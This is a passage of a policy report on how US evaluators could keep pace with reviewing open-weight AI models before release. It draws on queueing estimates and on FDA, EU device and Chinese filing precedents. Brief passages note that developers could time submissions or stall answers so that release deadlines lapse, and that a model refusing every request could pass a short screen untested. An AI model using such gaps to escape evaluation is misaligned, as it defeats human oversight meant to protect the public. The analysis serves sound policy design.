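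The calculation no longer holds if a law covers too many models. Three hundred reviews a year at five team-weeks each would need 30 teams, or 150 specialists, with no slack. Alibaba alone releases about 150 open Qwen models a year, which would occupy 15 teams if each model needed its own review.

### A deadline hides the queue

A queue can form only if models have to wait for their review. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release a model if the time allowed for review runs out, and so does the mandatory evaluation that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's requirement would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

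In the 60-model example, 73% of submissions to a five-team office would wait more than 30 days for a review to begin. If those models were released untested, the models behind them would move up the queue, so the actual share would be smaller. Meanwhile, the official average wait would look acceptable. A developer that wanted to avoid testing could also submit during a busy month.

Carvao quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews done within "a few days or a few weeks". With six teams in the example, the average time from submission to result would be just under six weeks. The review itself takes four of those weeks, so adding teams could not bring the average below four.

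A more basic problem, according to Khan, is that evaluators have no agreed tests for loss of control or for AI systems that improve themselves. Until evaluators agree on those tests, extra reviewers wouldn't shorten the reviews that need them.

### American generic drugs before 2012

A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug whose patents and other legal protections have run out. The generic's maker sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a shortened application showing that the copy matches the original. In March 2012 the FDA had more than 2,500 of these applications pending and took a median of about 31 months to review one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*. Companies were submitting 800 to 900 more each year.

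Little's law roughly reproduces the backlog. If 850 applications arrive each year and each stays for 31 months, about 2,200 should be pending at any time. The FDA's figure includes applications already under review. The actual number was probably higher partly because makers left inactive applications in the queue. PharmTech reported that many of the almost 3,000 pending applications were incomplete or had received rejection letters years earlier but had never been withdrawn.

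The backlog grew because the FDA's resources didn't keep pace with applications. The agency also had more factories to inspect, especially abroad. From fiscal 2008 on, it asked Congress in every budget request for the power to charge generic drug makers fees, but Congress didn't agree until July 2012.

The new law, the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA), raised $299 million in its first year. Of that, $50 million was a one-off charge on companies with applications already pending. The FDA expected many companies to withdraw applications to avoid paying. Citeline's *Backlog Backfire* reports that the number of pending applications instead rose substantially just before the deadline. The FDA started the programme on 1 October 2012 with 4,743 pending, almost twice the March figure, although the two counts may not cover quite the same things.

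With the fees, the FDA hired 1,176 people in three years, above its goal of 923. It needed them because it had planned for about 750 new applications a year and received about 1,000. By the end of 2016 it had acted on 92% of the old backlog. It had approved 58% of the applications, and companies had withdrawn about 20%.

GAO's *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA also got faster at reviewing new applications. The first review of an application took 28 months for those submitted in fiscal 2012 and about 14 months for those submitted in fiscal 2015.

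The industry's figures seemed to show the opposite, but both sets of numbers can be right. In *Statement by David Gaugh*, a vice president of the generic drug makers' association said the median time to approval had risen from 31 months in fiscal 2012 to an estimated 42 in 2014, and he expected 48 the year after. When an agency clears its oldest cases, their long waits raise that year's median even as the queue shrinks. RAPS's *Generic Drug Backlog at FDA* makes this point about a widely quoted median of 47 months, which included applications from before the fees began.

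But old files weren't the only cause of slow approvals. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) found that the median approval time hadn't fallen significantly over the programme's first five years, even though the FDA approved 2,700 generics, up from 2,309 in the previous five years. Pew attributes this to repeat reviews. When the FDA finds faults in an application, it sends the company a list of everything to fix, then reviews the application again once the company has responded. The FDA can't control how long the company takes. An AI evaluator that counted only its own working time would also leave out the weeks a developer spent fixing a model.

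The comparison with AI models fails in a few ways. A generic drug copies a product the FDA already understands, so reviewers ask much the same questions each time, while a new model may have abilities that nobody has tested before. Drug makers can't legally sell a product in the United States without approval, but a Chinese developer could publish its weights without any American review. And a drug that waits 31 months is still worth selling. DeepSeek released a successor to V4-Flash less than five months after the original, so an open-weight model that waited 31 months would be obsolete. Developers would withdraw many such models because reviewing them had become pointless, which would shorten the queue.

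Drug makers hurried to get into the queue before the fees began, whereas open-weight developers would probably hurry to avoid it by publishing before a mandate took effect.

### European medical devices after the rules changed

The European Union replaced its rules for medical devices in 2021. Makers of many devices need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. The new rules were stricter and required new certificates for devices already on sale, so notified bodies had to review these in addition to the usual new products.

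According to the preamble of a 2023 amendment, available on EU Monitor, the resulting delays occurred because notified bodies didn't have enough capacity and many manufacturers, especially small ones, weren't ready to show that they met the new rules.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies. By 28 February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications under the new device rules, and the bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The gap of almost 15,000 is only a rough measure of the backlog, because it includes refused and withdrawn applications, 9,724 of the filings asked for changes to existing certificates, and one application can lead to more than one certificate.

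Among notified bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a product and its maker's quality system, 51% said certification usually took 13 to 18 months after they signed a contract with the maker, and another 31% said 19 to 24 months. Signing the contract took less than two months in 65% of cases, but more than six months in over 1,300 cases.

Incomplete applications account for some of this. Only 14 of the 52 bodies that certify medical devices said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Bodies gave incompleteness as the reason for refusing an application 131 times, compared with 30 times for a lack of resources. The bodies could still be short of staff, because an overstretched body can accept an application and work on it slowly.

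The EU first responded by extending the deadline. Makers of higher-risk devices such as pacemakers got until the end of 2027, subject to conditions, according to the UK government's *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period*. The number of notified bodies also grew, from 39 in early 2023 to 53. Certificates rose by 48% in the year to February 2026 while applications rose by 15%, so the bodies seem to be catching up, though some changed how they count during that year.

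In May 2026 the EU added time limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) allows 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the maker's quality system, 90 days to check the product and 20 days to decide. The audit and the product check can run at the same time, so the maximum is about 170 days, much less than most bodies now take.

But a body can pause the clock while the manufacturer answers questions, up to four times during the audit and four more during the product check. The two sides agree how long each pause lasts. Missing a deadline doesn't directly affect the result, because the notified body must continue until it reaches a decision and can't refuse a certificate just because time ran out. The regulation doesn't add any assessors, but it requires the bodies to publish their completion times and costs every year, which may put more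 pressure on slow ones than the limits do.

The delays and stricter rules also affected what companies sell. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of the device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules.

This is the closest of the historical cases to the July FRONTIER Act, which would also rely on independent assessors that a government must approve first. It suggests that a market of assessors takes years to build, and that the government should have assessors in place before a deadline takes effect. The comparison is weaker on volume, because thousands of manufacturers needed certificates, many of them small firms with little regulatory experience, while a mandate for AI models would cover perhaps one or two dozen well-resourced developers.

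The EU could also let old devices stay on sale while they waited for a new certificate, but regulators have no equivalent for an unreleased open-weight model. Much of the European work was a one-off surge that should pass once existing devices are recertified, whereas AI developers would keep submitting new models.

### China's register of AI services

China already runs a large system of checks before launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company whose product only calls a model that another company has already filed goes through a lighter registration with the regulator's local branch.

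The system has grown quickly, from 64 completed filings by December 2023 to 302 by December 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, for a total of 748. The CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The 133 filings completed in those two months were almost twice the average for two months in 2025. Local offices had also registered 955 products that use filed models.

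These figures show that a government can process several hundred filings a year, but the CAC's notice doesn't give processing times or the number of applications refused or still waiting. Little's law gives the backlog if the wait is known, or the wait if the backlog is known, but the regulator publishes neither. A rising number of completed filings could mean that the CAC is working faster or just that more companies are applying.

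Unfiled products may amount to a hidden backlog. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI products that broke its rules, and failure to file or register was one of the main targets of the first phase. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a legal guide for companies, says the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in that phase. That total is more than six times the number of services and products on both registers, but it covers every kind of violation, so the number that had skipped filing is unknown.

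China's filing rules for open-weight models depend on who offers a service with them. According to the Mondaq guide, a company that puts an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public usually has to make a full filing. Writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents normally doesn't change its status. Substantial fine-tuning can, but the regulator hasn't published a threshold. Research and products that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China are exempt. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, also lists independently deployed and fine-tuned models among those that need a full filing.

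Publishing weights on a site like Hugging Face therefore doesn't seem to trigger the requirement by itself. Alibaba or DeepSeek has to file for its own chatbot in China, and so does each company that builds an independent service on their weights. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the filing totals don't equal the number of models or companies. One reason is that a single open-weight model can lead to many filings.

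The Chinese system is a poor guide to how long a test for dangerous capabilities would take. Its rules focus on content, privacy and political control, and require providers to respect "core socialist values". A reviewer can use a list of prompts to check whether a chatbot refuses forbidden political questions, but removing a model's safeguards and fine-tuning it for hacking takes weeks of specialist work. Missing something is also less serious for the CAC, because it can order a service offline later.

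## How could reviewers keep pace with releases?

An evaluator that can't hire more teams can shorten the queue by spending less time on models that need little attention. In the earlier example of 60 submissions a year, a one-week screen of every model would cut the work from 240 team-weeks to 150, and six teams would be busy 50% of the time instead of 80%. Other methods would save less, or would depend on companies and governments that the evaluator doesn't control. Any of these methods could miss a dangerous model, and the evaluator would still need a rule for reviews that run past the deadline.

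### A short screen before a full review

One team would spend a week running the same tests on each submitted model. Models that score well below a danger line could go ahead, and the rest would get a full review. Suppose that 15 of the 60 models need one and that it takes six more team-weeks each:

60 × 1 + 15 × 6 = 150 team-weeks

Without a screen, each model takes four team-weeks on average. If the 15 hard models would take seven team-weeks each with or without a screen, the other 45 take about three each without one. The screen saves two of those three team-weeks.

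By the same queueing formula, the average wait for a review to begin would fall from 1.7 weeks to less than a day. An agency could instead employ fewer people. Four teams with a screen would be busy 75% of the time, and models would wait about 1.3 weeks, less than with six teams and no screen.

The savings depend on how many models need the full review:

| Share needing full review | Team-weeks a year | Utilisation with six teams |
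|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 32% |
| 25% | 150 | 50% |
| 40% | 204 | 68% |
| 50% | 240 | 80% |

If more than half the models need a full review, screening them first adds work overall. This could happen if open-weight models become more capable while the threshold for treating a model as dangerous stays the same.

Screening would help more with the past year's 19 open-weight releases, because fully reviewing all of them would take 95% of two teams' time. If only five of the 19 needed a full review, the work would total 49 team-weeks. Two teams would be busy about half the time, and the average wait would fall from 46 weeks to less than one week. CAISI could probably staff two such teams on its present budget.

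Developers could also do the screening themselves. *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes that companies volunteer models with "materially new capabilities" for testing by CAISI. The government could then help states and businesses fix their weaknesses before release. The commentary argues that companies would take part to avoid a public backlash and perhaps stricter rules. This would cost the government very little, but companies that want a quick release would decide whether their own models need testing.

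### What it costs to clear the wrong model

If the screen catches 90% of the models that need a full review, it would wrongly clear one or two of the 15 such models each year. Some of those would be harmless, since a model can need a full review only because a week of testing can't show whether it is dangerous.

Nobody can recall open weights after release, so a model cleared by mistake can do harm for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Later attackers may also have better tools than the evaluators had.

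A false alarm costs much less. Six extra team-weeks come to about $200,000 in staff time at IFP's rates. The July FRONTIER Act counts an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage as catastrophic. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough break-even point:

$200,000 ÷ $1 billion = 1 in 5,000

On this reasoning, a full review is worth doing if there is more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that it would prevent such an incident. If the delay also cost the developer $5 million, the break-even point would be about 1 in 200. Both figures are crude, but they suggest that the screen for open weights should flag a model on fairly weak evidence. The office has capacity for the extra reviews, since even if it flagged 24 models instead of 15, six teams would be less busy than they were without a screen.

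A model that refused every dangerous request could easily pass the screen, so evaluators should remove its refusals before testing. They would also need to set the danger threshold low enough to account for the capabilities users could gain through better prompts and fine-tuning.

### One review per model family

Family-level review means testing the strongest model in a family thoroughly and applying the result to the others. Developers released at least 27 models from about 13 families in the past year. At five team-weeks each, reviewing every model would take 135 team-weeks, and reviewing one per family would take 65. Adding a one-week check of each of the other 14 models would bring the total to 79.

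That check matters because a later version can be much stronger, as DeepSeek's July update to V4-Flash was. OpenAI's blueprint calls for the law to set clear thresholds for when a later version needs re-evaluation, but it doesn't propose any. A threshold based on extra training compute would be easy to apply, but it might well have missed the DeepSeek update. A threshold based on test scores would have caught it if someone had tested the new version before release.

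OpenAI is concerned that reviews could discourage companies from releasing models in stages and improving them as they learn. That makes sense for a hosted service, but a developer can't undo an update to published weights, so each version needs at least the short check.

### Testing during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator with access to one could learn how the model works and adapt testing tools to it before the final version exists.

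Doing set-up and elicitation on an early checkpoint would mainly shorten the review period. In the middle estimate of 25 person-weeks, set-up takes three and elicitation takes four. Doing both early would leave about 18 person-weeks, which a team of five could finish in 25 days instead of 35, meeting a 30-day limit. Teams could also do this work in quiet weeks and put it aside when a finished model arrives.

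A reassuring result from a checkpoint may not hold for the finished model, because the last stage of training can make a model much more capable. V4-Flash, for example, improved through a change to that stage alone. A worrying result is more useful, since it gives the developer time to change its plans for publishing the weights.

Evaluators need to work closely with the company to keep pace with its releases. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Congress could require Meta or Nvidia to provide the same access, but it couldn't secure it for American evaluators at DeepSeek, which is based in China.

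### Automated suites

CAISI already uses automated suites, which are sets of tests that a program runs and scores, so further automation would save less time than one might expect. Running automated tests takes only three of the 25 person-weeks in the middle estimate. If software took over set-up as well, the total would fall by about a quarter, to 19 person-weeks.

Larger savings would require AI systems to do the skilled work, such as improving prompts, attacking the model and reading transcripts. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that outside assessors use AI this way. If AI halved the labour for those tasks and for testing modified models, a review would take about 17 person-weeks. Somebody would still have to check that the AI evaluator hadn't missed anything.

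Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows that a good suite can measure whether a model's answers are right, which CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not do. FedScoop reports that models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best models about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as having possible harmful uses. These scores can rank models, but they don't show what level of accuracy would make a model dangerous.

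Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test better than the skill. Open weights make it easier to keep test questions secret, because evaluators can run the model on their own computers without the developer seeing the questions.

Automated scoring is also less reliable in some languages. In a joint test of AI agents by several national institutes in July 2025, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). A screen that relied on such judges could clear a model that gives dangerous help in Hindi.

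### Sharing work between national institutes

If the United States and Britain both spent five team-weeks on each of the 19 open-weight releases, they would use 190 team-weeks in total. Dividing the releases between them would halve that to 95. Each country could then spend one team-week checking each model the other had reviewed, which would bring the total to 114.

Cooperation has saved much less so far. Adan and colleagues examined the three joint testing exercises that an international network of ten institutes published between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. The United States skipped the third. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in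 any of the three, and they found no later exercise.

Among the other members, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Canada wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. This widened what the tests covered, but writing questions doesn't add a team that can take over a review.

Sharing before release also needs the permission of the developer and sometimes of its government. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

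Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

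The American policy didn't last long. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, described this as a reversal of the policy. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the institute was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

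The dispute concerned closed models, but the same problem would arise with unpublished open weights. If the British could start only when the Americans had finished, two 30-day reviews would take 60 days. If the developer published as soon as the American review ended, the British result would come too late to stop the release. The institutes can share work much more easily after publication, when both can download the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights, but Moonshot had already made the model available to users online.

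Gottheimer's bill adds another limit by assigning the review to the NSA. A British test could inform that review but doesn't seem able to replace it.

### Contracted laboratories for busy months

Contractors could do some of the reviews when several developers release models at once. If the five-team office in the 60-model example sent ten reviews a year to outside laboratories, the average wait would fall from about 18 weeks to 2.2 weeks. Those ten reviews would cost about $1.3 million at IFP's staff rates, and probably more at commercial rates.

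A sixth permanent team would do slightly better, with a wait of 1.7 weeks, so contractors aren't a cheap substitute for permanent staff. They are more useful for peaks, because the government could pay for extra teams in August without employing them in November. But a laboratory would expect a retainer to keep trained people available, and evaluators would often be busiest at the same time.

Few laboratories could do this today. Khan notes that the pool of qualified auditors barely exists and would take years to build. She also questions whether private auditors are needed. Private assessors make sense when there is too much work for the government, as in FedRAMP, the US programme for checking the security of cloud services. With roughly five frontier companies, she argues, government reviewers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

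That argument is weaker for open-weight models, since nine well-known developers made the 19 releases in the past year and smaller ones made more. Khan herself considers a mix of public and private assessors reasonable if the volume grows.

The draft Great American AI Act would support such a mixture. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes the draft's IVO audits. According to FedScoop, the draft would also have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up testbeds where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. An IVO that audits a company's safety practices might not be able to fine-tune a model for hacking, so the government would have to check for that skill separately.

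Contractors could easily run public cyber tests. Permanent staff would have to keep the classified nuclear and biological work and check contractors for conflicts of interest, since a firm that tests models may also sell services to the companies that make them.

### When the review clock runs out

Even a well-run office will sometimes miss a deadline. The law can then allow the developer to release the model, require the developer to keep it private until the review ends, or give the evaluator more time. The table applies these rules to the 60-model example, with six teams and no screening.

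| Rule | Reviews unfinished at the deadline | Who bears the cost of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed after 30 days | about 51% | The public |
| One 30-day extension, then release allowed | about 22% | Developers for a month, then the public |
| Release held until the review ends | No deadline; results take just under six weeks on average | Developers |

These figures assume that teams finish every review, even after the model is released. If teams dropped reviews that passed the 30-day limit, the queue would shorten, but at least a third of reviews would still miss the limit, because reviews take four weeks on average and many take longer.

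With screening, the 45 easy models would get an answer in about a week. The 15 that needed a full review would take about 49 days, so only they would need the extension past a 30-day deadline, and almost all of them would finish within 60 days.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a single 30-day extension, and then permit release. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, so the bill's effect on open-weight models depends on whether those recommendations can include keeping the weights private.

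OpenAI's blueprint is weaker. It calls for a legal deadline but doesn't specify its length, and a developer could release "without penalty" if CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware. Even if CAISI finished in time, it could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would decide how to respond and publish both the findings and its response.

Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days later. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Only the power to block would help with open-weight models.

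One argument for a firm deadline is that officials have an incentive to delay. A reviewer who clears a dangerous model will face blame, while one who delays a harmless model for six months probably won't. Without a deadline, an administration could also stop a company it disliked by never finishing the review, and the company would have no decision to challenge in court. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. A company that waited 60 days for permission could also easily fall behind rivals that nobody reviewed, since DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with a stronger version after 98 days.

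Khan objects that a review deadline with automatic release "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A Congress that disliked the mandate could leave it in force but refuse to fund the reviewers. Developers could also answer questions slowly until time ran out, unless the clock stopped while the evaluator waited. Khan adds that holding a company liable after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

OpenAI's blueprint would impose the mandate only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. That would help in the first year, but not if Congress cut the budget later.

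The disagreement is largely about why reviews run late. If officials are slow, a deadline gives them a reason to hurry. If they have too few people, a deadline can't make them faster, and automatic release leaves the public to bear the consequences of Congress's decision. CAISI's $10 million budget makes understaffing the more likely explanation at present. Khan suggests either tying funding to the workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. The extension would help only if the increase in work was temporary.

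The law could also let a model go ahead on schedule if it passed the screen or if nobody had screened it within a couple of weeks. A flagged model would stay private until the full review ended, with an outer limit of perhaps 90 days and a right to appeal to a court. Most developers would then get a quick answer, and flagged models would no longer be released because of a shortage of reviewers. But a badly underfunded agency might not finish even the screens, so it would also need to publish the name of every model released without one.

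## How do drug companies' fees pay for drug review, and what has that done?

Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid much of the cost of reviewing their drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) lets the FDA charge a fee for each application and a yearly fee for each drug on sale. In return, the agency promises to reach most decisions by set deadlines. Reviews that used to take more than two years now usually take about one.

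Researchers still disagree about whether the deadlines let more unsafe drugs through, and critics say the FDA has come to depend on the firms it regulates. The agency has trouble keeping enough reviewers, even though the fees bring in about $1.5 billion a year.

### Drug review before 1992

By the late 1980s the FDA received more drug applications than its staff could handle. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, attributes the backlog to a workload that had outgrown the agency's appropriations. New cancer, antiviral and biological drugs were harder to evaluate, and yearly budgets made it difficult to hire and train reviewers for them. Companies also couldn't predict how long a review would take, because staffing varied between the FDA's divisions and reviewers often asked for more information late in the process.

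In 1992 the average drug review took more than 29 months, and 70% of new medicines were approved in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the Act, but other sources also found that reviews were slow. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, gives an average of 33 months for 1991. Researchers at Tufts University had also found that new drugs were approved later in the United States than in Britain, which became known as the "drug lag".

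Drug companies opposed fees when the Reagan administration proposed them in the 1980s. They feared that the Treasury would keep the money, or that Congress would cut the FDA's appropriation by the same amount. The 1992 law addressed both objections by letting the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing drugs and collect them only if its public funding was maintained. It also required the FDA to commit to faster reviews.

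The fees were also low compared with the cost of delay. According to a Congressional Research Service history of the Act, the industry estimated that each month of delay cost a company about $10 million, or more than $300,000 a day. The first application fee was $100,000, so it would have paid for itself if it brought approval forward by one day.

Congress initially authorised the user-fee programme for only five years. BioCentury's *The case for scrapping user fees* (2025) describes it as a temporary fix for a backlog, and says the fix became permanent and spread to medical devices, generic drugs and other products.

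### How the fees work

The FDA decides how much it needs to collect for the year and then divides that total among the companies. The calculation starts from a base amount, which for fiscal 2027 was $1,515 million, almost 6% more than the year before, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The agency then makes several adjustments:

- It adds an amount for inflation.
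- It adds money for more staff if its forecasts show a heavier workload. This is the "capacity planning adjustment".
- It adds sums that Congress wrote into the 2022 renewal, some of them for hiring and retaining staff.
- It raises the total if its reserve of unspent fees is too small and lowers it if the reserve is too large.

The law splits the result between the two kinds of fee:

application fee = 20% of the total ÷ expected number of full-fee applications

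programme fee = 80% of the total ÷ expected number of fee-paying products

For applications, the FDA uses the average number of fee-paying submissions over ten years, according to Lachman Consultants (2026). FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the resulting rates:

| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 | −1.7% |
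| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 | −1.7% |
| Programme fee, per product per year | $442,213 | $416,857 | −5.7% |

At the fiscal 2027 base of $1,515 million, before adjustments, about 66 full-fee applications would supply $303 million and about 2,900 products would supply the other $1,212 million. The real numbers will differ somewhat, but the income is steady because most of it comes from drugs already on sale. Their number changes slowly, while the number of applications can change a lot from year to year.

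The rates fell even though the base rose, so either the adjustments were smaller than the year before or the FDA expects more payers. Lachman Consultants suggests the cause could be staff cuts in 2025 or a recovery in fee-paying applications.

Several rules reduce what some applicants pay. A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee on its first application. The agency can also waive or reduce a fee that would block innovation or harm public health. Drugs for rare diseases usually pay no application fee. A company whose application fails can resubmit the same product without paying again, so one fee may cover several rounds of review. If the FDA refuses to accept an application for review, it refunds 75% of the fee. A company pays at most five programme fees a year for the different strengths and forms of a drug under a single approval.

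#### The appropriations trigger

An appropriations trigger lets an agency collect fees only if its public funding stays above a set level. PDUFA sets that level at the FDA's 1997 appropriation, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review. Without these rules, Congress could cut the FDA's appropriation by a dollar for every dollar companies paid, and reviews would get no faster.

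The trigger seems to have limited at least one proposed cut. FDA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Summary* proposes cutting the agency's appropriation by 11.4%, to $3.2 billion, and raising user fees by 4%. According to Medtech Insight's *Trump's Preliminary 2026 HHS Budget Plan Protects US FDA User Fee Collection*, an earlier draft of that budget also cut public funding, but not by enough to suspend the fees. However, the trigger sets only a minimum, and the White House could propose cutting the FDA's public funding by more than $400 million without breaching it.

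The FDA also can't collect a year's fees until Congress passes an appropriations law that allows it to. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the agency could keep spending fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new drug applications that required a payment. Fees therefore help an agency get through a late budget, but it still needs Congress to pass one.

#### Deadlines and renewal

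Every five years, the FDA and industry representatives negotiate a commitment letter, which sets out what the agency will do with the money. The FDA's best-known promise in it is to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that would be a significant improvement on existing treatment. For most new drugs, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, which is why the Chamber's figures for median approval times today are 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones.

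To "act" means to approve the drug or send the company a letter listing what is wrong with it. If the FDA misses the date, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides, whereas Gottheimer's AI bill would allow release when time runs out. The FDA has to report how often it meets its goals, and a poor record would weaken its position in the next negotiation.

Congress then has to pass a law to renew the fees. It has done so six times, most recently in 2022, when the president signed the renewal on 30 September, the day the old authority expired.

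### How much of the cost do the fees cover?

Estimates of fees' share of funding range from about half to about 80%, mostly because they measure different things. The broadest covers the whole FDA, which also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco. Fees from all its programmes made up about 49% of its budget in fiscal 2025. The White House's request for fiscal 2027 would raise that to 54%, with $3.9 billion in fees and $3.3 billion in appropriations, according to *FDA budget proposal* (Eglovitch, 2026). Claud (2026), in *FDA’s Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda*, sees a deliberate shift in funding from taxpayers to industry.

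The share is higher for drug review alone. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has put it at about 75% of the drug division's budget, while fees cover more than 60% of drug reviews according to National Law Review's *The Cost of Free* (2025). *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) found that fees paid about 80% of the salaries of staff who reviewed new drugs in 2018. It also found that average fees rose from $66 million a year in 1993–1997 to $820 million a year in 2013–2017. PDUFA fees were supposed to add to public funding, and in dollar terms they did, but they grew so much faster than public funding that they now pay for most of the work.

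### Did reviews get faster?

Reviews got much faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The KFF Health News summary says the average for all new drugs fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, says the drug lag has largely disappeared, and the Chamber claims that about 70% of new medicines now win their first approval in the United States. Both groups have a stake in the programme, but the direction of the change isn't in dispute.

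It is harder to show how much of the gain came from the fees, because approval times had started to fall before 1992. The FDA was already under pressure from AIDS patients to speed up, and companies may have learned to submit better applications. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) estimated this earlier trend and found that approval times fell substantially faster once the fees began. This is better evidence than simply comparing approval times before and after the fees began, although it can't rule out the effect of some other change at about the same time.

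The improvement most likely came from the FDA having more reviewers. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) looked at the number of staff and the source of their funding separately. It found that approval times depended on how many people the FDA employed, and it didn't seem to matter whether fees or appropriations paid for them. If that is right, the same money from taxpayers would have worked about as well, but Congress had not supplied it in the decade before 1992.

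In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the value of faster review under PDUFA. Getting a drug to market sooner gives its maker more time to sell it under patent and lets patients use it earlier. They put the gain at $7 billion to $11 billion for producers and $7 billion to $20 billion for patients. At $100,000 per year of life, the combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

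For comparison, they estimated that drugs submitted after the fees began and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. This figure assumes that every one of those drugs reached the market because of PDUFA and that none of them helped anybody, so it probably overstates the harm from withdrawn drugs. But it leaves out drugs that turned out to be more dangerous than expected and stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The estimated gains are also based on what buyers were willing to pay, which isn't the same as the drugs' effect on their health.

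Faster review hasn't shortened the whole process. Darrow and colleagues found that the time from the start of human trials to approval stayed at about eight years between 1983 and 2017, even as the FDA's review time fell from more than three years to less than one. The fees sped up the review they paid for, but most of a drug's development happens before review.

### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

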